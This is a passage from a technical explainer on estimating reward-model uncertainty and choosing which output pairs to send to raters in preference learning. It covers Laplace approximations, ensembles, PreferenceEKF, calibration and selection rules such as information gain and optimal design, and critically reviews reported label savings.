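Keeping the distributions separate loses information, however. After the answer, the errors in the two scores are correlated, so if A is better than its estimate, B probably is too. The variance of the gap is 1.33, but ignoring the correlation gives 1.67, which would lead the developer to overestimate how much is left to learn about the pair. Separate distributions also provide no information about new outputs, a serious limitation when most outputs appear in only one comparison.

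With many comparisons, the errors in the estimated scores become approximately normal. Liu and colleagues stress that the size of these errors then depends on how well the comparisons connect the outputs. If nobody has compared an output from one group with an output from another, more labels within each group can't show which group is better.

A Gaussian-process preference model also uses normal distributions, but lets an answer about one output change the estimates for similar outputs. The developer chooses a kernel, a function that converts the similarity of two outputs into a correlation between their scores. If output C has a prior correlation of 0.8 with A and none with B, the answer above also raises C's mean by 0.27. Outputs unlike any that raters have compared keep their prior variance.

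The time needed for the standard calculation grows with the cube of the number of outputs, so doubling the outputs makes it take about eight times as long. The uncertainty also depends on the kernel. For example, if two answers about South Africa's president are identical except that one gives the wrong name, a kernel based on wording would make the model predict with near certainty that their scores are close.

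### Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts with a trained reward model. It centers a normal distribution on the most probable parameter values and gives it the same curvature as the posterior at that point. If many nearby values explain the answers almost as well, the posterior falls away slowly and the distribution is wide.

The simplest version covers only the reward model's final layer. Let z be the list of numbers with which the language model represents an output, and let the reward be a weighted sum of those numbers. The curvature matrix is then

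H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(zA − zB)(zA − zB)ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over all comparisons and λ sets the strength of the prior. The standard deviation of an output's reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). For the language model LLaMA 7B, z has 4,096 entries and H has about 17 million, which is manageable.

The factor p(1 − p) changes whenever the parameters do, so in principle the developer has to recalculate the whole sum after each answer. *RewardUQ*, a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, follows earlier work in leaving out the factor to avoid this. Because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, each answer then counts as at least four times as informative as it is. Rescaling the uncertainty can correct this on average, but an answer about a very unequal pair still counts as much as one about a close pair.

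Other versions cover more of the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model by training small added matrices instead of the original weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies the Laplace approximation to about 6 million LoRA parameters after standard training, without changing the trained weights. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) uses this method to counter reward models' overconfidence about outputs unlike the training data. It represents each output's reward as a normal distribution centred on the ordinary model's prediction.

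A Laplace approximation describes only the area around one solution. Neural networks can often fit the same labels with very different parameters that give new outputs different scores, and the approximation misses this variation. The developer also has to recompute the approximation after retraining. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a trained model to infer a posterior directly from a few examples in its input.

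### Ensembles on a frozen language model

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained from different random starting points, and their disagreement measures uncertainty. Training several full-size models takes a lot of compute. To use less, one design freezes the weights of a single language model and trains many small networks, called heads, on its representation of each output.

Heads trained on the same labels can become too similar. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained 100 heads on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and avoided this by building each head as the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one. The heads disagree about everything at first. The trainable network learns to compensate for the random one, but only on outputs like those in the training data, so the heads continue to disagree about unfamiliar outputs.

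After every 64 answers, the team updated the main reward model, including its underlying language model, then froze the language model and trained the heads. The extra networks added less than 5% to the number of parameters. The answers came from a simulator that chose randomly according to the Bradley-Terry formula. This simulator was itself a reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The simulated noise therefore had exactly the form assumed in training the heads.

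An ensemble can exaggerate uncertainty because comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores. Two heads might predict the same differences between answers, but one might score every answer 5 points higher, which would look like strong disagreement. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps scores close to zero. Asghari and colleagues instead measure how much the heads disagree about the probability of each choice, which doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a head's scores.

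Ensembles can also understate uncertainty. If the frozen language model represents a true statement and a false one in almost the same way, the heads will have difficulty distinguishing them and may all predict the same wrong gap. In *RewardUQ*, methods that relied on a frozen model did much better when the developer had already trained that model to predict preferences. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which varies predictions by switching off random parts of a network. No method was best in every setting. The main training set was UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI system.

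### PreferenceEKF

Most of these methods retrain on all the answers so far whenever a new one arrives. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, which updates a Gaussian posterior using only the latest answer. Zhou and Biyik tested it mainly on simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run, and not on language models. Each comparison was between two short segments of behaviour, and the reward model gave each segment a total reward.

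**The subspace.** Most of the experiments used a small reward network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which has more than 4,000 parameters. PreferenceEKF expresses all of them through a list z of only 200 numbers:

θ = θ* + Az

Here θ is the full set of parameters, θ* is a fixed starting point and A is a fixed matrix. The covariance matrix of z has 40,000 entries, whereas the covariance matrix of θ would have more than 16 million.

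To find A, Zhou and Biyik trained the network on eight labelled pairs for 420 steps. After the first 20 steps, they saved the parameters at every second step, which gave 200 snapshots. They then used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the parameters had moved, and took these as the columns of A. They set θ* to the last snapshot. Random directions also worked, especially in larger subspaces, and require no initial labels.

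The posterior can't represent reward functions outside the subspace. If the true reward function lies outside it, the posterior can concentrate on a wrong one without any sign of a problem.

**Prediction and update.** A Kalman filter estimates a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, such as an aircraft's position from radar readings. In PreferenceEKF the hidden quantity is z, and the measurements are raters' answers. The filter stores a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Before each answer, the prediction step leaves μ unchanged and adds 0.0001 to each variance, which keeps the filter from becoming too certain to learn. Let y be 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 if the rater chooses B. The update then has four steps:

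1. Calculate ŷ, the predicted probability of choosing A when z equals μ.
2. Calculate H, which shows how much ŷ would change with each entry of z. H is proportional to ŷ(1 − ŷ).
3. Calculate the total variance S = HΣHᵀ + V, where V is the assumed variance of the noise in an answer, and the gain K = ΣHᵀ/S.
4. Replace μ with μ + K(y − ŷ), and Σ with Σ − KSKᵀ.

A standard Kalman filter requires a straight-line relationship between the hidden quantity and the measurement. PreferenceEKF uses an extended Kalman filter (EKF), which replaces the logistic curve with the straight line tangent to it at the current mean. Zhou and Biyik recalculated this line five times per answer.

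They set V to 0.07. To see why this choice matters, suppose the only unknown is the gap, with mean 0 and variance 1, and a rater chooses A.

| Calculation | New mean | New variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian update | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| One filter update, V = 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| One filter update, V = 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

A choice between two equally good outputs has a variance of 0.25, and with that value the filter almost matches the exact update. A variance of 0.07 corresponds to a rater who picks the better option about 92% of the time. That value suits Zhou and Biyik's tasks, where about 5% to 15% of the simulated labels were wrong. But close pairs are common in RLHF, and for those a filter set to 0.07 would update too much after each answer.

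When the filter is confidently wrong, it instead updates too little. If the mean gap is 4.6, it predicts a 99% chance of choosing A. A choice of B should then lower the estimate by almost 1 point, but one filter update with V at 0.07 lowers it by only 0.14, because H is close to zero. The small update limits the damage from a misclick but also makes a confident mistake slow to correct. Zhou and Biyik report that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings.

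After each update, PreferenceEKF draws 100 values of z from the posterior and converts each into a complete reward model using the equation for θ. It averages the models' predictions to get the probability of the next answer. The more these predictions differ, the more uncertainty remains, and PreferenceEKF uses the differences to estimate the information gain from each possible question.

**Results.** The main experiments covered 12 tasks, including robot running, pen twirling with a robotic hand and maze navigation. Each method received the eight initial labels and then 60 more, all generated from the simulator's true rewards with Bradley-Terry noise. Zhou and Biyik measured the probability each model assigned to the labels of 3,000 test pairs, and summarised each learning curve by the area under it. Higher numbers in the table below are better.

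| Method | PreferenceEKF's lead over this method | Gain from adaptive over random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Dropout | 0.25 | −0.02 (p = 0.83) |
| Laplace approximation | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.01 (p = 0.064) | 0.03 |
| PreferenceEKF | – | 0.01 (p = 0.077) |

The differences without a p-value were statistically significant. PreferenceEKF clearly beat three of the four other methods and roughly tied with last-layer sampling, which runs a long random search for plausible weights. But it trained in about 12 minutes, compared with 780 for last-layer sampling, and was about five times as fast as the ensemble. Adaptive selection didn't reliably improve PreferenceEKF, so its good results came mostly from how it learned from answers rather than from the choice of questions.

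Some of PreferenceEKF's lead may also have existed before the first of the 60 questions. Zhou and Biyik note that it often started well ahead of the other methods, and a head start can increase the area under a learning curve, as fast learning can. However, PreferenceEKF still did best when they removed the initial labels, and also when every method used only five sampled models.

When Zhou and Biyik used the reward models to train control systems, all the methods led to similar performance, even though some had produced better reward models. In a smaller test on three tasks with camera images, they froze the network's image-processing layers and used the filter to update only the head. The filter performed about as well as an ensemble. The frozen-layer design is the closest to a language-model reward model, but they say it is unclear whether the method will work for models of that size.

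### Testing whether the probabilities are right

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often raters make each choice. Among pairs where it predicts a 70% chance of choosing A, raters should choose A about 70% of the time. To test this, a developer sets aside some comparisons, groups them by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with how often raters actually chose A.

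| Comparisons | Average predicted chance of A | Share of raters who chose A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by group size. In this invented example, it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. The model is overconfident, most of all when its predictions are strongest.

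A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. For example, if the order of the outputs is random, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't rank anything. Developers therefore also use measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice. It penalises uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones. In Zhou and Biyik's calibration test, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error, but an ensemble with adaptive selection had a better Brier score.

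These measures also don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In this section's first example, A had a 50% chance of winning under the prior because the gap was unknown, but a gap known to be exactly 0 gives the same 50%. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs to check whether the true gaps fall inside the model's predicted ranges as often as they should. This requires many independent answers on some pairs or a simulation with known scores.

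*RewardUQ* tests predicted ranges using ordinary labels. It calculates an upper and a lower limit for each choice probability and measures how far the actual share of choices falls outside them. This error was below 0.01 for the two model sizes whose calibration it examines closely, while the ordinary calibration error was below 0.1. But a range from 0% to 100% would have an error of zero, so the low error could mean that the ranges were wide. *RewardUQ* therefore also scores models on how often they are confident and right rather than confident and wrong.

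The test pairs should be a random sample of the outputs the reward model will judge. Adaptively chosen pairs are unusually uncertain, so good calibration on them is weak evidence of good calibration on ordinary pairs. If the test raters make the same mistakes as the training raters, a model can predict their choices with perfect calibration and still be wrong about which output is better.

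## Choosing which pair to ask about next

Before asking a question, a developer can use a posterior to estimate how much the answer would help. A selection rule scores every candidate pair this way and picks the one with the highest score. The common rules are designed for different goals, so they often pick different pairs.

Suppose a developer has five outputs for one prompt, and the posterior for each score is a separate normal distribution.

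| Output | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| E | −1.0 | 1.5 |

A and B are probably the best two, C and D are almost certainly close in quality, and E could be anywhere. The main rules would pick these pairs:

| Selection rule | What it looks for | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | The least predictable answer | C and D |
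| Information gain or D-optimal design | The largest expected fall in uncertainty | D and E |
| Widest interval, a form of G-optimal design | The gap with the largest standard deviation | B and E |
| Remaining uncertainty | The pair whose order is furthest from settled | D and E |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two outputs that could each be the best | Usually A and B |
| Swiss tournament | Outputs with similar running scores | A and B, then C and D |

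### Predictive entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. If a rater will choose the first output with probability p, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Predictive entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain, so the pair with the highest entropy is the one whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Picking that pair takes little compute because it can be done with an ordinary reward model, without a posterior.

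But a pair that the developer knows is tied also has a predicted probability of 0.5. The next answer has an entropy of 1 bit, yet it can't change what the developer believes about the gap. Suppose the gap in another pair is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The answer again has an entropy of 1 bit, but it raises the probability that the chosen output is better from 0.50 to 0.88. The uncertainty about the gap falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, so the information gain is 0.47 bits.

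Calculating the gain this way takes a trial update for every possible answer to every candidate question. With 10,000 candidate pairs, that means 20,000 trial posteriors. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid this with an equivalent formula that needs only the current posterior:

information gain = h(average of p) − average of h(p)

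Both averages run over the posterior. The first term is the total unpredictability of the answer, and the second is the part that would remain if the developer knew the scores. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 for the known tie and 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 for the pair with a gap of ±2.

To estimate the gain, a developer draws M reward models from the posterior and records their predictions p₁ to p_M for a pair:

gain ≈ h((p₁ + … + p_M)/M) − (h(p₁) + … + h(p_M))/M

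The two pairs below have the same predictive entropy, but the estimated gain is about 80 times as large for the pair on which the models' predictions differ.

| Predictions of four sampled models | Average | Predictive entropy, in bits | Estimated gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.004 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.294 |

The samples can come from an ensemble or from dropout, as in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). With few samples, the estimate of a pair's gain is unreliable. With five models that nearly agree, it is about 20% too low on average. This bias affects all pairs alike, so it doesn't change their order. Random errors do change the order, and a rule that picks the pair with the highest estimate tends to choose pairs whose estimates are too high.

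The two rules can disagree even when neither pair is a known tie. For example, one pair might have a mean gap of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and another a mean gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Under Thurstone's model with d = 1, the first pair has the higher entropy (1.00 bits compared with 0.79), but the second has the higher gain (0.23 bits compared with 0.04). Houlsby and colleagues point to demonstrations in which entropy-based selection repeatedly asked about cases near the boundary between two answers. In RLHF, where many outputs are about equally good, the same rule could use much of the comparison budget on pairs whose answers are close to random.

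Information gain depends entirely on the posterior. If every sampled model makes the same confident mistake about a pair, the estimated gain is close to zero, and the rule skips the question that would expose the mistake. The rule also accounts only for the gain from the next question. Finding the best set of questions is generally too hard to compute, although Houlsby and colleagues cite results showing that picking one question at a time can be nearly as good.

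### What an answer reveals about the weights

The developer also needs to know which answers reveal most about the reward model's weights. As in the Laplace approximation, let the reward be a weighted sum wᵀz of an output's features, and let x = zA − zB be the feature difference. The gap is then wᵀx, and the chance that a rater chooses A is p = σ(wᵀx). Let y be 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is

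y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap is simply y − p. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p). This curvature shows how sharply an answer distinguishes between nearby values of the gap, and its size, p(1 − p), is the Fisher information. Because the gap changes in proportion to x when the weights change, the information about the weights is

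I = p(1 − p) xxᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a tie, 0.105 for a gap of 2 and 0.018 for a gap of 4. If x stays the same, about 14 answers at a gap of 4 give a developer as much information as one answer about a tie. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

However, the feature difference x varies from pair to pair. Two identical outputs are tied, but x is 0, so the answer contains no information about any weight. The simplest case with a trade-off has one feature with a weight of 1, so x equals the gap.

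| Feature difference | Chance of choosing the better output | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5.0 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.17 |

The most informative pair here has a gap of 2.4, which is far from a tie, since the rater chooses the better output 92% of the time. With several features, a pair can differ greatly on each feature and still be close to a tie, because the differences can cancel out. An accurate but curt answer and a friendly but vague one may be equally good overall, and a rater's choice between them reveals a lot about how much accuracy matters relative to friendliness.

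D-optimal design combines the two factors. It adds up the information from all the answers in a matrix H, the same curvature matrix as in the Laplace approximation, and picks questions that make the determinant of H as large as possible. This shrinks the volume of the region that contains the plausible weights. For a single new question,

det(H + p(1 − p)xxᵀ) = det(H) × (1 + p(1 − p)v),

where v = xᵀH⁻¹x is the current variance of the gap. If the posterior is normal, the information gain in bits is approximately ½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)v), so both rules rank single questions in nearly the same order. A known tie has v = 0 and a gain of 0. The pair with a gap of ±2 has a variance of 4, and the formula gives 0.50 bits. The exact answer was 0.47, so the approximation works well even though that distribution is far from normal.

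The developer doesn't know p, so the calculation uses the current reward model's prediction. If an early model is overconfident, some close pairs will get a p(1 − p) near zero and the developer won't ask about them. In a neural network, the features also change with retraining. Shen and colleagues apply the formula to the final layer only, and Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models.

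Developers usually send questions to raters in batches, and the 50 pairs with the highest separate scores may be near copies of each other. The determinant for a whole batch accounts for this, since the second copy of a question adds less than the first. But there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 pairs from 1,000, too many to compare. Shen and colleagues instead score each pair by how much the determinant for the whole pool depends on it, then take the highest-scoring pairs. Two identical pairs still get identical scores, so both can enter the batch. Adding pairs one at a time and updating H after each addition avoids this. H depends only on predictions, so it can be updated before raters answer.

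### Designs fixed in advance

Without the factor p(1 − p), the calculation doesn't depend on raters' answers, so a developer can choose all the questions before any rater starts work. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) develops a way to do this when raters rank lists of outputs, including lists of two, which are comparisons.

The design gives each question i a probability π(i). Let the columns of the matrix Aᵢ be the feature differences for every pair in list i, and let

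V = Σ π(i) AᵢAᵢᵀ.

In 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a theorem about designs in which each question has a single feature vector. Mukherjee and colleagues generalise it to matrices. If there are d features and the questions together cover all of them, three statements are equivalent:

- π makes log det V as large as possible, which is D-optimal design.
- π makes the largest value of tr(AᵢᵀV⁻¹Aᵢ) over all questions as small as possible, which is G-optimal design.
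- That largest value is exactly d.

The trace measures how uncertain the gaps in list i remain, relative to the number of answers. So the design that most reduces overall uncertainty also protects best against a large error on any one question. The third statement gives a simple way to check whether a design is optimal.

Suppose the only features are accuracy and friendliness, and the developer can ask three questions. The two outputs differ by 1 in accuracy in the first, by 1 in friendliness in the second, and by 0.5 in both in the third, mixed question. The optimal design splits the labels equally between the first two questions and leaves out the mixed one. The traces for the three questions are then 2, 2 and 1, and the largest equals the number of features. Asking all three equally often would raise the largest trace to 2.5, so the developer would need 25% more labels to get the same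 worst-case precision.

The benefit can be much larger when an important feature is rare. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a case with three features in which only one question provides information about one of them. With 1,000 questions, random selection rarely asks that question, and its error bound is about 300 times as large as the optimal design's, ignoring constants and logarithms.

With d features, an optimal design never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different questions. That is 55 for 10 features but 8.4 million for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, so the limit is of little use with a language model's full representation.

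With a fixed design, many raters can work at once and conventional confidence intervals remain valid. Leaving out p(1 − p) makes little difference when all gaps are small. Mukherjee and colleagues assume limits on the weights and features that keep every gap at or below 2, so p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25.

The main disadvantage of a fixed design is that raters keep answering questions about pairs whose order is already clear. For a version in which raters score each output separately, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the chance of misordering a pair with gap Δ after n questions is at most 2 exp(−Δ²n/(4d)). Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of questions needed for the same guarantee. Their design nevertheless doesn't take the gaps into account, and they acknowledge that it may not be optimal for ranking.

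### How many labels it takes to order every pair

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build the gaps into the design. They ask how many labels a developer needs to get the order right in every pair of a fixed pool, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This number is the label complexity. Earlier guarantees for RLHF covered the worst possible pool, whereas theirs is instance-dependent, meaning that it depends on the features and gaps in the pool at hand. It rests on these assumptions:

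- The gap in every pair is a weighted sum of d known features, and x has a length of at most 1.
- Answers are independent and all follow the same known curve, usually the logistic function.
- No pair is exactly tied.
- The developer knows a lower limit on p(1 − p) for the most unequal pair.
- The developer can ask about the same pair repeatedly.

Let λ be the share of labels that each pair receives and H(λ) = Σ λ p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The difficulty of the pool is then

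ρ* = minimum over λ of the maximum over pairs of xᵀH(λ)⁻¹x / gap².

The numerator is the variance of the estimated gap, multiplied by the total number of labels. G-optimal design uses only this variance. Dividing by the squared gap allows larger errors in pairs with a clear winner, so more labels go to close pairs.

Zhao and Jun's algorithm starts with a warm-up round based on G-optimal design. In each later round, it directs labels towards unsettled pairs, refits the model, and drops pairs whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold that halves every round. At the end, it repeats all the questions from these later rounds and fits the final model to the new answers, because the confidence bound in the proof holds only for questions chosen without using the answers.

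They prove that the main instance-dependent term in the number of labels is ρ* times some logarithmic factors. They also prove that any method with the same guarantee for logistic answers needs an average of at least

8κρ* log(1/(2.4δ))

labels, where κ is p(1 − p) at the largest gap in the pool. If that gap is 2, 8κ is 0.84, and the main term is close to the best possible apart from the logarithms. If it is 4, 8κ falls to 0.14 and the result is much looser.

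The full bound has other terms that dominate at realistic budgets. With 10 features, 100 pairs and δ = 0.05, the formula for the warm-up round requires more than 1.7 million answers. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how difficulty depends on the gaps, but not for planning how many labels to buy.

Zhao and Jun also propose a much simpler greedy rule, which picks the pair with the highest remaining uncertainty:

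remaining uncertainty = half-width of the gap's confidence interval − |estimated gap|

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 ± 2 and another has 0.2 ± 0.5. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the order is settled and the remaining uncertainty is 2 − 3 = −1. The second pair has a remaining uncertainty of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the rule picks it.

Their example of the advantage has d pairs with no features in common. One pair has a small gap, ε, and the others have a gap of 1. A rule based on G-optimal design spreads labels almost evenly until the hardest pair is settled, so the total number of labels grows as d/ε². The greedy rule stops selecting easy pairs, so its total grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the greedy rule has no comparable guarantee for pools in general,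 and its intervals are calculated from adaptively chosen questions, which the confidence bound doesn't cover.

Ordering every pair correctly also takes many answers. If a pair shares no features with others, about 1,500 answers are needed before a 95% confidence interval for a reward gap of 0.1 excludes zero, and about 150,000 for a gap of 0.01. Getting such a pair wrong does almost no harm, since the two outputs are nearly equally good.

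### Finding the best output

A developer who only wants the best output can stop asking about poor ones early. In a duelling bandit problem, a system repeatedly picks two options, observes which one wins and tries to concentrate its choices on the best. Stanford's textbook chapter *Action* distinguishes this goal from measurement, which reduces uncertainty about preferences. A bandit method tries to make good choices despite that uncertainty.

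Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, draws one set of scores at random from the posterior and picks the output with the highest score. When the posterior is wide, the chosen output varies from draw to draw. As answers accumulate, the choice varies less, so exploration decreases without a separate schedule. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) uses two independent sets of draws to pick the two options for a comparison.

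With the five outputs at the start of this section, A is best in about 71% of draws, B in 27% and E in 2%. When the two draws give the same output, as they often do, a developer paying for labels would redraw one of them. Most of the resulting questions compare A with B. The method almost never asks about C and D, because neither could plausibly be the best.

Wu and Liu's version, as described in *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021), keeps a separate distribution for each pair's win probability, based on that pair's wins and losses, and sets aside options that are unlikely to be the overall winner. Because it doesn't need scores, it still works if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which the Bradley-Terry model can't represent. In such a cycle, no option beats all the others. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) instead looks for the Copeland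 winner, the option that beats the most others, which always exists although several may tie.

Wu and Liu prove limits on regret, which is the total, over all comparisons, of how much worse the chosen options are than the best one. Regret matters when the comparisons are part of a live service, because users have to read the poor answers. A developer pays a rater no more to compare two poor answers than two good ones, so low regret doesn't by itself make a method good at collecting training data.

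Other bandit rules use upper and lower limits on each choice probability. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, adapt two of them to language-model outputs:

- InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range between the limits. It comes with a bound on the number of comparisons needed to identify the best output.
- MaxMinLCB first picks the output whose lower limit against its toughest rival is highest, then pairs it with that rival. It comes with a guarantee about regret.

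A known tie has a range of zero, so InfoMax avoids the entropy rule's main mistake, which is choosing such pairs. But all these methods need realistic uncertainty estimates. If the posterior is too narrow, Thompson sampling settles on one output too early, and the developer may never find a better one.

### Tournament pairing

In a Swiss tournament, everyone plays in each round, against opponents with similar results so far. This requires neither a posterior nor features. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, uses this system to rank 150 documents with a language model as the judge. It pairs documents at random in the first round and by closest number of wins after that, with no rematches.

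The information formula explains why this can work. If every output has its own score and no other features, each comparison has a coefficient of +1 on one score and −1 on another, so the feature difference has the same length for every pair. Pairs whose scores are equally uncertain then differ mainly in p(1 − p), which is largest for near-ties. Near-ties are therefore the best choice, which is the assumption behind the tournament.

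A win count is a poor final score, however, because opponents differ in strength. *HumorRank* (2026), which ranks language models by how funny their output is, uses running scores only for pairing and fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the results afterwards. It also favours pairs that have met less often. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, warn that a Swiss tournament separates the best and worst outputs well but those in the middle less clearly.

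A variant called Swiss InfoGain pairs outputs by the highest p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one output beats the other, instead of by the closest running score. Despite the variant's name, this quantity approximates predictive entropy rather than information gain. It is highest when p is 0.5, whether the outputs are known to be tied or nothing is known about them. The method has no posterior, so it can't distinguish these cases.

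Tournaments suit a fixed set of items that each appear in many comparisons, unlike the outputs in most reward-model datasets.

### Matching the rule to the goal

To rank all five outputs from the start of this section, a developer has to determine the order of C and D, even if that takes thousands of answers. If the developer only needs the best output, they can ignore C and D and concentrate on A and B. But as Zhao and Jun point out, a model that identifies the best output may still confuse the second-best with the third.

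A reward model has to score outputs that no rater has compared, so learning the order of these five matters less than learning about the features they share with future outputs. D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about all the weights together, including weights for features that rarely vary in practice. A developer who knows what kinds of output the model will score can instead choose pairs that minimise the variance of its predictions for those outputs. Houlsby and colleagues offer a similar version of information gain that counts only information about chosen parameters and averages over the rest.

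The choice also depends on how the labels will be used. Some developers fine-tune an AI system on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For this purpose, Melikidze and colleagues designed two rules that select pairs with a large gap between the two options instead of pairs that are nearly tied. If raters differ in reliability, the developer also has to choose whom to ask, and can score each combination of a pair and a rater by information gain.

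## How many labels adaptive selection saves in experiments

Researchers usually report the benefit of adaptive selection as a percentage of labels saved. They measure how well a model does with a certain number of adaptively chosen labels, then count how many randomly chosen labels it needs to do equally well. These percentages can make small improvements look large. If going from 10,000 to 20,000 random labels raises accuracy from 70% to 71%, a method that reaches 71% with 10,000 labels saves 50% of the labels, although it is only one point more accurate than random selection with the same number of labels.

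None of the four main experiments in this section collected new answers from people. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated every answer in their test of Swiss InfoGain. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) tested BAL-PM on comparisons that people had already made. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) used labels from GPT-4, and Melikidze and colleagues used labels from another language model, Qwen 3 235B, for ActiveUltraFeedback.

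| Method | Source of labels | Baseline | Adaptively chosen labels | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss InfoGain | Simulation with independent noise | Random pairs | About 2,500 | 86% fewer comparisons |
| BAL-PM | Existing human comparisons | Random pairs | Up to 24,000 | 33% fewer labels |
| Active preference learning, for fine-tuning | GPT-4 | Random pairs | Up to 768 | Win rate 1 to 6 points higher |
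| ActiveUltraFeedback, for fine-tuning | Qwen 3 235B | Random pairs and other rules | 5,000 to 10,000 | Better than 60,000 baseline labels |
| ActiveUltraFeedback, for reward models | Qwen 3 235B | An existing dataset of about 60,000 pairs | 40,000 | Equal to the full dataset |

### Swiss InfoGain and its unclear budget

The largest saving comes from the simplest setting, a simulation by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos. They gave each of 100 items a true value from a normal distribution and simulated comparisons with noise that was independent across answers. The probability of a tie was one third for equal items and lower for unequal ones. They then measured the correlation between each method's estimates and the true values.

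The paper's baseline, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs, needed more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform Swiss InfoGain. A round-robin design, in which every item is compared with every other item, needed more than 15,000. The paper reports these results as 86% and 83% greater data efficiency. Both percentages imply that Swiss InfoGain used about 2,500 comparisons, since 1 − 2,500/17,500 is 0.86 and 1 − 2,500/15,000 is 0.83. This matches the paper's average of "fewer than 2500 pairs" for this experiment.

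But for an earlier experiment, meant to compare the methods at equal budgets, the paper reports around 550 comparisons for every method except the round robins. Swiss InfoGain still did better than a round robin of all 4,950 pairs, which had a correlation of about 0.96. If Swiss InfoGain actually used nearly 2,500 comparisons, it had more than four times the budget of the random baseline.

A rough calculation suggests that the larger number, 2,500 comparisons, is more likely to be correct. With 550 comparisons, each item appears in only 11. According to the paper, an item that is 400 points better than another wins about 90% of the time. Ignoring ties, 11 comparisons per item could give a correlation of at most about 0.89, even if every opponent were equally good. With 2,500 comparisons, the limit is about 0.97. The published pseudocode doesn't show which number is right, because it ranks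 all the pairs and then queries every one, which would exceed both budgets in the first round.

So the budgets in the earlier experiment were probably unequal. The 86% figure doesn't rely on that experiment, but it depends on conditions rare in reward modelling. With 17,500 comparisons, each item appears 350 times, whereas most outputs in a reward model's training set appear once. The simulated items also had no features, so comparing them gave no information about items outside the tournament.

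### BAL-PM and repeated prompts

Melo and colleagues used human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, which another team collected in 2020. The pool contained about 92,000 labelled pairs, but each method received a pair's label only after selecting that pair. Every method started with 320 labels and added 320 per round, up to 24,000. After each round, the researchers retrained an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model and measured the probability that the ensemble gave to the human choices in a separate test set.

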